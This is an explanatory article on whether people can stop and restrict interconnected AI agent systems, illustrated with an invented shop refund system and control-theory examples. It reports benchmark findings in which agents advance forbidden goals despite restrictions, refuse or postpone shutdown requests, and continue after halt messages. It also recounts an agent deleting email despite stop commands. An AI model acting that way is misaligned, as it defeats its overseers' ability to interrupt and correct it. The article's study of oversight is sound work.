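# Controllability of interconnected AI systems and multi-component agent architectures

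## Agents, tools and services joined into one system

The controllability of interconnected AI systems is people's ability to stop, redirect or restrict a system of many AI agents, programs and outside services working together. Its study belongs partly to AI safety and partly to older engineering fields, such as control theory and distributed computing. It has become a practical concern because companies now connect AI models to one another, to their own databases and to other companies' services, and let the combined system make payments, change files and send messages. It is usually easy to build an off switch for one of these parts, but it is harder to say whether such switches together give people control over the whole system.

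### From a model to an agent

Such a system is built around a large language model, a neural network that produces only text, in response to a prompt. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) explains how the software around the model turns that text into action. The software gives the model a list of tools, which are functions it can request, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the details to fill in. The software reads the call, runs the function and can add the result to the model's next prompt. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* gives the example of a search agent with one tool that searches the web and another that saves the results in a database. The model writes a call to the second tool, and ordinary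 program code saves the results, so the model never accesses the database directly.

Many tools work through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. For example, a payment company's API may accept a refund request only if it includes a transaction number, an amount and a credential, such as a secret key or temporary token, which proves that the sender has permission. In Weber's account, the software surrounding the model holds the credentials, so a person can remove an agent's ability to make payments by canceling a key, without changing the model. Jim Sherlock, a security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, recommends giving each agent an identity separate from that of the human who launched it, permissions for its own task only, and credentials that expire.

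An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions through tools. Weber uses the term more broadly, for any component that answers a prompt, with or without tools. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) requires an agent to observe an environment and act on it. The narrower sense is more useful here because a model without tools cannot take actions such as making a payment. Most agents run in a loop in which the model works out a next step, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats the process until it judges the task complete. The software keeps a record of earlier messages and results, which serves as the agent's memory, and feeds it back to the model each round.

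Parts other than agents also matter. A component is any part that can act or pass on work, such as a model, an agent, a tool, a data store or another company's service.

### How work passes from one component to another

One agent can serve as a tool for another. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task and assigns the pieces to other agents, and a subagent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do one piece of the work. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, describes a very simple form of this arrangement in a product called Mistral Vibe. The parent agent calls a tool that starts a new agent with its own message history and session folder. The parent waits for the subagent to finish, and receives its messages and summaries of its tool results. The code lets the parent start only approved kinds of subagent, currently only one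 meant for exploring, so that the parent cannot accidentally hand work to a subagent that can change files. Other products let the parent and subagents run at the same time, which is faster but gives a supervisor more to track.

In a delegation chain, one agent hands work and authority to another, which may hand them on again. How much of each the first agent keeps depends on the design. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a manager pattern, in which the main agent calls specialists as helpers and stays responsible for the final answer. It also describes a handoff, in which a triage agent passes a case to a billing or refund agent. That specialist takes over the case, and the triage agent may play no further part.

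A component can also pass work to another that is not running yet. A message queue stores pending jobs and may deliver them seconds or hours later, when the program that added them may have finished. A scheduled job is a program that starts at a set time, such as two o'clock every morning. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, describes agents that staff without technical training can set to run on a schedule or when an event occurs. Shared memory is a store that several agents read and write, so one agent can follow a note that another left the day before. Queues, schedules and shared memory need not contain any AI, and people who think of the system as "the agents" easily forget them.

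### Who can command and who can see

Builders can connect these components in many ways. The layout matters to anyone who may have to intervene, mainly because it determines who can command whom and who can see what.

In a chain, the designers fix the order of the steps in advance, and the output of each step becomes the input of the next. (A delegation chain is different and can arise in any layout.) The designers hold the authority, and no agent in the chain commands another. Each step has access only to the data the process passes to it. Weber notes that such workflows typically start on a schedule or an event and then run unattended. Some have checkpoints where people inspect the intermediate results, but nobody monitors the process between checkpoints.

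In a hub layout, as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines it, every communication link has the orchestrator at one end, so the subagents cannot message each other directly. The orchestrator splits the request into subtasks, monitors progress and, as *InconLens* (2026) describes it, decides whether to continue, revise the strategy or terminate. It has the widest view of any agent in the system. According to Reid and colleagues, the subagents generally cannot see the full task. This layout is convenient for a human supervisor, who has one obvious place to check on the system and give orders. It also makes the whole system depend on the orchestrator, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, warns of a single point of failure. The hub is still the common choice. Weber reports that central control dominated among published case studies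 from one development platform in 2025, and that the coding agents of four major providers all use a main loop that delegates to subagents.

Peer networks have no central orchestrator. In the fully decentralised form, every agent can message every other, so ten peers have 45 links to monitor, compared with ten for an orchestrator with ten subagents. The agents divide the work by voting, by auction or by posting on a shared "blackboard". Reid and colleagues describe a looser variant, in which a company's personnel, finance and IT departments each run a long-lived agent for their own tasks. These agents start without full knowledge of the network and have to discover one another. A department head in such a company might well have authority over one agent and no view of the others. Hybrid systems combine an orchestrator with a limited number of direct links between its subagents.

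The open network connects agents from different companies, and it is where a company can see the least of the agents it works with. Its best-known standard is A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and address in a fixed format. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, explains that an agent from another company can find the card and send a task without a human arranging the handoff. The standard treats the receiving agent as opaque. The company that delegates the task gets a task number and a series of states, but the foundation says it does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It can make requests of that agent, but the other company decides how the agent runs.

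Any of these layouts may include guardrail agents, which check what other agents receive and produce, and block or modify actions that break a rule. They do none of the task itself, and Weber treats them as an addition that leaves the layout unchanged. But a guardrail can only check what passes through it, so its value still depends on the layout.

### How far such systems are in use

Companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are joining them together. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026 in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures include agents that work alone. For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), Deloitte asked 501 American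 business leaders about coordinated groups of agents, and only 15% said their organisations had scaled them across functions. Many of those organisations used them for low-risk work. Deloitte surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the share among all companies is presumably lower.

Usage records suggest that deep hierarchies of agents managing other agents are rare today. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 7,244 sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Only 7.8% of the sessions started a subagent, and no subagent started another. However, counting subagents is a poor measure of interconnection in the wider sense, because it would miss a single agent that joins a larger system by writing to a queue and calling an outside payment service.

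At the leading edge, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, and that a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at once, including subagents. Links between companies are also spreading. The Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations, lands in major cloud platforms* reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and some have it in production. Inside companies, there is often no single hub. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey in which the median enterprise ran three orchestration platforms side by side, and 21% could not halt runaway agent spending in real time.

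### A refund, step by step

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. An online shop has automated its refunds with seven components.

The orchestrator reads customers' messages, opens a case for each complaint and assigns the work. A research agent can look up orders and delivery records but cannot make payments. Shared memory holds the case files, which all the shop's agents can read. A payments agent turns approved cases into refund orders and places them in a queue. The queue delivers each order to the API of another company's payment service and retries failed deliveries. The shop's payment key is in the queue's settings. After a few refunds got lost, staff added a nightly job that compares the approved cases in shared memory with the refunds the payment service has confirmed, and puts any missing refunds back in the queue.

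On Monday afternoon a customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived broken.

| When | What happens | Who holds authority | Where the state is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15:00 | The orchestrator opens a case | The orchestrator, under standing rules that staff wrote | The orchestrator's message history and a new case file in shared memory |
| 15:01 | The research agent checks the order and the delivery | The orchestrator gives the command; the research agent may only read records and add notes | The research agent's own history; its findings go into the case file |
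| 15:03 | The orchestrator marks the case "approved" | The orchestrator, because staff let it approve refunds below £100 | Shared memory |
| 15:04 | The payments agent writes a refund order and places it in the queue | The payments agent, which has a credential for the queue | The queue, and the payments agent's history |
| 15:10 | The queue delivers the order to the payment service | Whoever controls the shop's payment key | The queue, until the payment service confirms receipt; then the payment company's records |
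| Tuesday 02:00 | The nightly job finds the confirmation and leaves the case alone; without one, it would queue the refund again | The nightly job, with a credential that staff set up months ago | Shared memory and the payment company's records |
| Wednesday | The payment service moves £60 to the customer's bank | The payment company, under its contract with the shop | The payment company's and the bank's systems |

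The orchestrator controls only part of this system, although it would look like a hub on an organisation chart. It directs both of the other agents and can see everything up to the moment of approval. But it has no authority over the nightly job, cannot see into the queue, and receives only the information about the payment service that the company running it chooses to report, much as in an open network. No human takes part in this refund. Staff exercised their authority beforehand, when they wrote the rules, issued the credentials and set the timetable.

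Every component in the shop's system can be stopped. Staff can shut down each of the three agents, pause the queue, lock the shared memory and cancel the nightly job, and the payment company can suspend its own service. If an employee notices at 15:05 that the refund claim is fraudulent and shuts down the payments agent, the agent stops at once. But the £60 may still reach the customer on Wednesday, because the agent sent the payment order a minute earlier. Reid and colleagues observe that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. Similarly, being able to stop every component does not guarantee that staff can stop a payment already under way.

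## What controllability means for a part and for the whole

Whether the shop's staff still had control over the £60 refund at 15:05 depends partly on what control means. Control engineers call a system controllable if an operator can steer it into any state. In discrete-event theory, which deals with systems that change in steps, a rule is controllable if a supervisor can uphold it by blocking only the events within the supervisor's power. Researchers on AI agents call a system controllable if people can interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs. Each definition shows a different way to have control over the parts without having control over the whole.

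### Steering a system into any state

The classical definition goes back to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán. It describes a system by its state, a list of N numbers x that captures everything relevant about the system at one moment. An operator acts on the state through inputs u. In the simplest, linear case, the state changes at the rate

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

The matrix A records how the numbers in the state affect themselves and one another, and B records which of them each input reaches. Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), call the system controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time. That is possible exactly when the matrix

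[B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B]

has rank N, meaning that its columns point in N independent directions. The columns of B are the directions in which the inputs push the state immediately. Those of AB are the directions that the push reaches by passing once through the system's own links, and so on.

A property is compositional if a whole always has it whenever every part does. Controllability in Kálmán's sense is not compositional, and two very simple components are enough to show it:

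x₁′ = a·x₁ + u
x₂′ = a·x₂ + u

The prime stands for a rate of change. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the deviations from plan in the hourly spending of two identical agents, a is the rate at which a deviation grows or fades without intervention, and u is a budget dial that acts on both agents equally. For one agent alone, N is 1 and the test matrix is the single number 1, which has rank 1, so an operator with only that agent can bring its spending to any level.

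For the pair, B is the column (1, 1) and AB is the column (a, a). The second column is just a times the first, so the rank is 1 where the test requires 2. Subtracting one equation from the other shows what the operator has lost:

(x₁ − x₂)′ = a·(x₁ − x₂)

The input cancels out of the gap between the agents, so the gap equals its starting value multiplied by eᵃᵗ, however the operator sets the dial. If one agent is overspending by £100 an hour and the other by £40, the operator can bring either of them back to plan, but never both at once.

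There are two ways to restore control. One is to give each agent its own dial, which raises the rank to 2. The other is to give the agents different rates a₁ and a₂, which also raises the rank to 2 because the columns (1, 1) and (a₁, a₂) then point in different directions. But different rates help little if they are nearly equal. The gap now changes at the rate a₁(x₁ − x₂) + (a₁ − a₂)x₂, so the dial affects it only through the small factor a₁ − a₂. If the rates differ by 0.01 and both agents start on plan, the operator has to push their spending about £100 off plan before the gap opens at £1 per hour. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) calls such a system "almost uncontrollable" and argues that this is the more important thing to know in practice, since the inputs it requires may be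 excessively large.

An operator who can bring a system to a state may not be able to keep it there. In the example, holding both agents steady requires a₁x₁ + u = 0 and a₂x₂ + u = 0, so a₁x₁ must equal a₂x₂. With the single input u, the operator can pass through any pair of spending levels but can hold only the pairs that satisfy this equation. In general, an operator needs at least as many independent inputs as there are quantities to hold at chosen values. This limit matters more than the rank test to someone who wants to keep a system restricted.

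The counterexample does not apply to a true off command. The dial adds the same push to two processes that both keep running, so the difference between them remains. An off command ends the processes by replacing both equations with one fixed condition, "off", whatever state each agent was in. A single broadcast can therefore stop any number of identical agents in different states. Kálmán's test also requires every combination of states to be reachable, whereas a full stop requires only one. The counterexample therefore gives no reason to think that stoppable parts can form an unstoppable whole. It is relevant to selective stops, which end one specified effect while the rest of the service continues. To halt the agent handling a fraudulent claim and leave its twin running, staff need a command that reaches only one of them.

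### Counting the places to intervene

In a large network nobody knows all the numbers in A, so Liu and colleagues ask what can be learned from the wiring alone. They call a network structurally controllable if some choice of non-zero link strengths passes the rank test. Almost every other choice then passes too, and the exceptions require exact coincidences among the link strengths. From the wiring they calculate the smallest number of driver nodes, which are nodes that need their own inputs. A chain needs one, at the top. A star, in which a hub points to three outer nodes, needs three: the hub and any two of the others. An input to the hub alone reaches every outer node but cannot set their states independently. An orchestrator with three subagents has the same shape, so someone who controls only the orchestrator may not be able to put each subagent into whatever state they like.

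When the method was applied to real networks, gene regulation networks needed separate inputs at about 80% of their nodes, while several social networks needed very few. Surprisingly, driver nodes also tended not to be the most connected nodes.

Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to an assumption behind it. In the model as Liu and colleagues apply it, a node's state changes only when another node or an input acts on it, except where the data include a link from the node to itself. In most real systems, a node's state fades or recovers by itself, at its own rate. Once the model includes such rates, a single input is enough to control any network, whatever its wiring. The proof connects one input to every node, removes all the links between nodes and gives each node a different rate, which extends the case of unequal a's from two components to N. Since one choice of numbers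 passes the rank test, almost all do. Cowan and colleagues consider this conclusion true but impractical, and treat it as a reason to doubt that structural controllability is the right tool.

For AI systems the doubt seems justified. Agents do not follow linear equations, and one small change in the assumptions changes the answer from 80% of the nodes to a single input, so a company cannot use either figure to decide how many of its agents need an off switch. The excluded coincidence is also quite ordinary in software, because a company may well run fifty copies of one agent with identical settings, while two animals or two power stations hardly ever have exactly the same rates.

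### Keeping events within a rule

Much of the shop's activity consists of separate steps, such as approving a case or delivering an order. In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham survey the theory they founded for such systems. They describe a system by L, the set of all sequences of events that can physically occur. Some events are controllable, which here means only that a supervisor can prevent them. Others, such as a machine breakdown or a lost message, are uncontrollable. The supervisor follows the events so far and decides which controllable ones to disable next, but it cannot force any event to happen.

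A specification K is the set of sequences that people want to permit. Let K̄ stand for K together with every beginning of a sequence in K, and Σᵤ for the uncontrollable events. The specification is controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄

A specification is controllable if, after any permitted sequence of events, every uncontrollable event that could come next produces another permitted sequence. Otherwise, the system can leave the specification through an event the supervisor cannot prevent.

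The shop can disable approving, queuing and delivering. It cannot disable the payment, which takes place at another company, or control when a fraud is discovered. Suppose the rule is that no money moves after staff have flagged a claim as fraudulent. The sequence "approve, queue, deliver, flag" obeys the rule, but "pay" can follow and break it. The rule is therefore uncontrollable, no matter how many of its own actions the shop can disable. Ramadge and Wonham prove that every such specification has a largest controllable part, which may be empty. For the shop, that part depends on whether a fraud check can be conclusive. If it can, the shop should hold each order until the check is complete. If a fraud might be discovered at any later time, the shop can guarantee the rule only by delivering no refunds.

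A supervisor that blocks everything is safe but useless, so the theory also requires supervisors to be nonblocking, meaning that the system can still finish its task from every point it can reach. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze with one-way doors, one of which the supervisor cannot shut. The animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive supervisor lets either animal leave first and then shuts the other in its room.

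Supervisors that are nonblocking on their own can block each other. Suppose the shop's finance department installs a program that keeps a refund order out of the queue until the case file is closed. Customer service installs another that prevents anyone from closing the case file until the refund order is in the queue. Every refund goes through with either program alone, but none does with both, because each program blocks one step until the other step is done. Ramadge and Wonham show that two nonblocking supervisors remain nonblocking in combination only if the behaviours they allow do not conflict, meaning that any partial sequence of steps allowed by both can be continued to a completed task allowed by both.

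Engineers can check for such conflicts before installing anything. If they find one, they can add a coordinator that restores the guarantee, as *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains. But these checks become difficult as systems grow. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) calculate that ten machines with only five states each have about ten million joint states. Separate supervisors are meant to avoid working through all of those, but they don't account for how they interact, and coordinating them can require the full computation again. An AI agent has far more than five states because its state includes its entire message history, so an exact check is realistic only for a simplified model of what each agent is allowed to do.

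The conflict stops the shop from paying refunds, but it does not let a forbidden payment through. Ramadge and Wonham show that if two controllable specifications contain only prohibitions, and never require a task to be finished, then the two together are also controllable. The danger from a conflict is more indirect, since staff with a growing pile of unpaid refunds may be tempted to switch off one of the supervisors.

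### Control over AI agents while they run

In *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) call an AI agent controllable if explicit control signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it does its ordinary work when nobody sends such a signal. They derive five requirements. Higher-priority signals must prevail over the task (authority). A stop must take effect in time, and the agent must not continue by another route, such as using a different tool or delegating to another agent (interruptibility). Control must be binding while the agent runs, not merely encouraged in training (runtime enforceability). It must last through long tasks and later messages (persistence). People must be able to inspect afterwards what happened (auditability).

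This is much closer to what the shop needs than Kálmán's definition, since the shop doesn't need to steer its refund system into every possible state. But it concerns the AI system's behaviour, while the shop cares about payments. For systems of many components, it makes more sense to define controllability by effects, the changes in the world that people want to permit or prevent, such as a payment or a deleted file. A system is then controllable if an authorised person can stop, redirect or restrict its effects in time and make that intervention last.

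Several neighbouring properties are easy to confuse with it. A component is stoppable if an authorised person can end its own activity on command. The payments agent was stoppable at 15:05, and the refund it had queued was a separate matter. (Getting the £60 back on Thursday would be a reversal, a further property that has a formal test of its own.)

Observability is the ability to infer a system's internal state from its outputs. Control usually depends on it, since staff who cannot tell a fraudulent case from an honest one must treat both alike. But observability does not guarantee control, since staff may see on the payment company's status page that a refund is pending and have no way to stop it.

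Alignment is the tendency of an AI system to act as people intend. Li and colleagues regard it as necessary but insufficient, because it shapes what a system does by default, while controllability determines whether people keep their authority when the default is wrong. A system can have either property without the other. For example, people may have full control over a badly behaved agent in a sealed test environment but lack control over a well-behaved agent that has a payment key and no off switch.

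A reliable component tends to do what its designers built it to do, which can make the system harder to control. The shop's queue, for example, retries a fraudulent refund just as it retries a legitimate one.

### Whether single agents yield when told to

Li and colleagues built a benchmark, ControlBench, to measure how often agents fail to yield to a restriction. It contains 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories of security violation. Each task has an objective, a restriction or stop condition, a behaviour the agent must not complete, and a criterion for judging the outcome. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. They worked in isolated containers with access to files, a command line and the web, and the researchers planted fake passwords for them to find. A run counted as a failure if the agent materially advanced the forbidden behaviour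 despite the restriction.

Without added safeguards, the failure rate was 0.63. Safety rules from a public collection reduced it to 0.58, and a system that automatically selects such rules and learns new ones from earlier failures reduced it to 0.59. The failure rate was highest for gathering information about internal systems, at 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. The agents often acknowledged a restriction and added words of caution, but still made progress towards the forbidden goal.

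The 0.63 figure from ControlBench combines failures to refuse a task with failures to halt one, so it is not the chance that an agent ignores an off switch. The agent receives each task as its opening prompt, and the researchers generated the candidate tasks with adversarial techniques designed to draw models into harmful work. The right response is often to refuse at the outset rather than to stop partway through. The restriction may be only implicit, and a second AI model reads the record of the run and labels it harmful or not. Li and colleagues report rates by type of violation, not by type of control signal, so their breakdown doesn't separate the two kinds of failure.

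The comparison between agents with and without safeguards is also slightly uneven. Agents without safeguards had 900 seconds per session and up to eight retries, while the others had 600 seconds and up to five. This may explain part of a difference of four or five percentage points. The benchmark is still good evidence that written rules are a weak form of control, and that an agent's polite acknowledgement of a rule is a poor predictor of what it will do next.

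Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested stopping much more directly. They took records of agents working on ordinary programming tasks, cut each one off partway, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from the trusted operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. On two of the three sets, the researchers showed the model the history without executing its commands, so the tests measured the model's decision to stop and couldn't show whether a running process would have ended. Even so, when the task is harmless and the request is explicit and verifiable, most current models usually comply.

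The averages hide large differences. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, failed to comply in 11.7% of tests on the hardest set. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, its failure rate on that set rose to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23.0%. Suspicion of unsigned requests is also useful, however, because any outsider can halt an agent that obeys every stop message. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in files that the agents read during their work, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in one.

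All these tests measure how an agent responds to a request. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that an instruction to stop, however firmly worded, is still one more consideration for the model to weigh. The alternative is to enforce the stop outside the model. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, compared the two approaches on the same task. Agents that received a halt message stopped in 23% of runs. A small program in the surrounding software, which ended the agent's loop as soon as the message appeared, stopped all 120 runs across six models. This is expected, because the program does not depend on the model's response. In a related experiment with two older OpenAI models, the halt arrived as an ordinary message in 20 runs, and the agents acknowledged it but continued in all of them.

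An agent is corrigible if it is willing to accept correction or shutdown by an authorised person. Munirathinam's results show that an agent can be stoppable without being corrigible. The agent's willingness matters less when a stop can be enforced, but it still matters if the agent can get round the enforcement or pass its work to something else before it is stopped.

### From stoppable parts to a stoppable whole

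Suppose, then, that every component of a system has an enforced off switch that works. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that the simple case for switching a dangerous system off assumes that people can identify the activity in time, trace it to components within their reach and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. For a system with many components, those assumptions need spelling out further. To get from "people can stop each part" to "people can stop the whole", one has to add seven premises:

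1. The person in charge has a complete inventory of the components that can produce the effect.
2. That person has authority over every one of them, including the practical means to use it.
3. The stop arrives before the effect does.
4. Nothing restarts a stopped component or takes over its work.
5. There is no residual activity, meaning effects that still occur after the agent that set them in motion has stopped.
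6. Where a stop relies on an agent's cooperation, that agent's willingness does not depend on what other agents do.
7. The cost of stopping is one that the person can bear.

If all of these premises hold, the person can stop the whole system, because they know every source of the effect, can shut each one down in time and can accept the consequences of doing so, and nothing brings the effect back. But having a working off switch for each component does not establish any of these premises, and most of them are false for the shop's refund system.

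The inventory is the easiest to get wrong, and in the shop the nightly job is the component most likely to be left out. That job also takes over the work of a stopped component. If staff shut down the payments agent and delete the fraudulent order from the queue, but leave the case marked "approved", the job will queue the payment again overnight. The staff's authority does not extend to the payment company, which has a working off switch that they are not allowed to use. The order that remains in the queue after the agent that created it has shut down is the simplest example of residual activity.

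Whether an intervention comes in time depends on people as much as on machines. Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding and intervening, but add that automatic limits can act before anybody understands what is wrong. The intervention has to be finished before the effect occurs. An employee who notices the fraud at 15:05 has five minutes until the queue delivers the order, and could easily spend them finding out who is allowed to pause the queue.

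The premise about willingness matters when agents can influence one another, though it has no bearing on a refund. An agent that accepts shutdown when tested alone might behave differently if another agent asks it to keep going. Game theorists study this possibility with an off-switch game for several agents. Tests such as those of Biyani and colleagues cannot settle the question, because each test gives a single request to a single model.

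Cost is the premise engineers are most likely to leave out, because it doesn't affect whether the switch works. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access to a system but find it increasingly hard to intervene, because it no longer has a workable alternative. The shop might accept stopping all refunds for an hour to catch one bad £60 claim, but stopping them for a month might ruin it.

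Connected systems can still be controlled, and Sienicki and Sienicki reject the inference that they are uncontrollable by nature. They write that switching a system off is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, and that good isolation, monitoring, coordinated authority and rehearsed procedures can preserve control over a distributed system. Large computer networks have run for decades on many machines in many places, and their operators routinely take services down.

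Logic also supports the optimists on one point. The seven premises are jointly sufficient for stopping the whole, but not all of them are necessary, because people can sometimes block an effect without stopping the parts that are trying to produce it. A control point is a place in the system where an intervention can block or change an effect, such as the shop's payment key. If the employee cancels the key at 15:05, the queue cannot deliver the order at 15:10, and the nightly job will also fail when it tries to repeat the order. The employee can do this without a list of the agents, without their cooperation, and without knowing that the nightly job exists.

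Controllability depends less on the number of components than on whether an authorised person can close every route to the effect in time. In the shop, every refund needs the payment key, so an employee can stop a refund by cancelling the key, but only before the payment company accepts the refund order. Cancelling the key also delays every honest customer's refund until staff issue a new key. If another agent in the company holds a second key that nobody has recorded, the employee will believe the route is closed when it is still open.

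## Work that continues after an agent is stopped

Work that an agent started can continue after the agent stops, and sometimes the agent itself is slow to stop. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an alignment director at Meta who watched an agent built on OpenClaw delete her email while the stop commands she repeatedly sent from her phone had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 messages. In another case, an Australian telecoms company's bot kept mistakenly sending out field technicians while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not recall those already sent.

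### Four acts that people call stopping

"Stopping" an agent can mean ending its process, withdrawing its authority, cancelling its pending work or undoing its completed effects. In the shop, staff end the payments agent's process by shutting down a program, withdraw its authority by cancelling a credential, and cancel its pending work by deleting orders from the queue. To undo a completed refund, they have to get £60 back from a customer.

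An attempt to end a process can fail without anyone noticing. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested the software that surrounds an AI model and runs its tools. In one test, a person pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for ending a program, while the agent was running a 30-second command. The software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three runs the command ran to the end and completed its side effect.

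Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found similar faults in six widely used frameworks for building agents. The tests used small fixed programs in place of AI models, so the results depended only on the frameworks. In all five Python frameworks, Khan could cancel a run, receive confirmation, and still see the tool's effect occur if the tool was running on a separate thread, which the cancellation did not reach. In the sixth, written in JavaScript, this happened even without a separate thread.

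Pausing an agent for human approval was no more reliable. Five of the frameworks can hold an action until a person approves it, but other actions in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. Khan then ran four live models on one framework, LangGraph, with tasks chosen to provoke the fault, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the fault is probably much rarer in ordinary use. It is also avoidable. For example, OpenAI's kit rejects a time limit on a tool that it cannot interrupt.

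Withdrawing authority works even on a process that will not end, but revoking a token, a temporary credential, does not by itself invalidate credentials derived from it or stop work that another service has already accepted (Zhu and Wang, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, 2026). *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity altogether. An agent whose session has ended may still be registered with other systems that trust it.

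### Where residual activity comes from

Most residual activity comes from features that engineers add on purpose, to keep work going when something fails.

A subagent can keep running after its parent is stopped, especially if it runs as a separate process or on another company's server. Stopping the parent stops the subagent only if the software passes the command down. Khan collected 13 public reports of failed stops, pauses and restarts, including one in which a nested part of a LangGraph workflow kept running after a cancellation. Zhu and Wang note that if the subagent belongs to another company and communicates with its parent through the A2A standard, a request to cancel its task doesn't guarantee that the work has stopped.

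A message in transit or in a queue can still be delivered after its sender stops, and automatic retries let the work survive a fault at the receiving end. Retries can also repeat work that has already succeeded if the confirmation was lost. Khan found a related fault in LangGraph. When a step performed an action and then paused for a person's approval, it restarted from the beginning once the person approved, so the action happened twice.

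Stopping an agent can even trigger a scheduled job. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. This is a sensible way to arrange a backup, but staff must disable the task before they stop the agent.

Credentials stay valid after the agent that used them has been stopped, and any program with a copy can use them. Zhu and Wang add that a service may prepare an operation with a token's authorisation and complete it later without checking the token again. It is also hard to decide how much to revoke. *VERA* (2026) considers agents that have received authority through several routes. Revoking everything downstream of one grant can disable a shared agent that still has valid permission from someone else. But a revocation that stops at one organisation's boundary can miss agents further down the chain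 that belong to another.

Stored plans are a problem more specific to AI. A conventional program resumes only the work it was coded to resume, but an AI agent interprets whatever text it finds. If one agent leaves the note "next: refund the remaining customers" in shared memory, another may read it the next day and treat it as its own unfinished task. Deleting the note may not help if an agent has already summarised it elsewhere. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore argues that recovery must cover the original memory, its summaries, workflow rules, permissions, cached plans and shared files. The survey says earlier studies motivate this requirement but don't prove it. The risk is plausible, since agents under test at OpenAI resumed a message channel in July 2026 after the service that carried it was rebuilt.

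### Sixty refunds at 14:00

The shop's refund system shows how these mechanisms combine. At 14:00 on a Monday, an employee discovers that a batch of approved refund claims may be fraudulent, and stops the orchestrator. Sixty refunds of £60 each, £3,600 in total, are at different stages:

- Eight are approved in shared memory, but the payments agent has not yet written orders for them. Its credential for the queue lasts until 15:00.
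- Forty are in the queue. The queue will deliver 39 of them within minutes. The other failed earlier and is due for a retry at 14:30.
- Twelve are with the payment company, which has confirmed receipt but will not move the money until Wednesday.

The nightly job will run as usual at 02:00 and queue any approved refund that the payment company has not confirmed. Suppose the employee takes just one more step at 14:00.

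| Further step | Refunds customers still receive | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | The payments agent writes the last eight orders, the queue delivers all 48, and the 12 settle |
| End the other two agents | 60 | The queue delivers its 40 and the 12 settle; the nightly job queues the remaining eight |
| Revoke the payments agent's credential | 60 | The same, because the nightly job has a credential of its own |
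| Clear the queue | 60 | The 12 settle, the payments agent adds the last eight, and the nightly job puts the other 40 back |
| Cancel the shop's payment key | 12 | The 12 settle; the queue cannot deliver the other 48 |

Ending every agent does not prevent any refunds; it only delays eight of them until the small hours. Clearing the queue delays 40 refunds and appears to have worked completely until 02:00. The payments agent's credential is valid for another hour, but this hardly matters in either case because the agent needs only a few minutes to write eight orders.

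Cancelling the payment key is by far the best single step, because all 48 undelivered refunds need that key. It stops £2,880 from being paid out, but it does not remove the orders. By 14:10 the payments agent has added its eight orders, bringing the queue to 48. At 02:00 the nightly job finds no confirmation for any of them and adds each one again. If staff clear the claims on Tuesday and issue a new key, the queue will hold 96 orders for 48 refunds, and the shop will overpay by £2,880 unless the payment company recognises the repeats.

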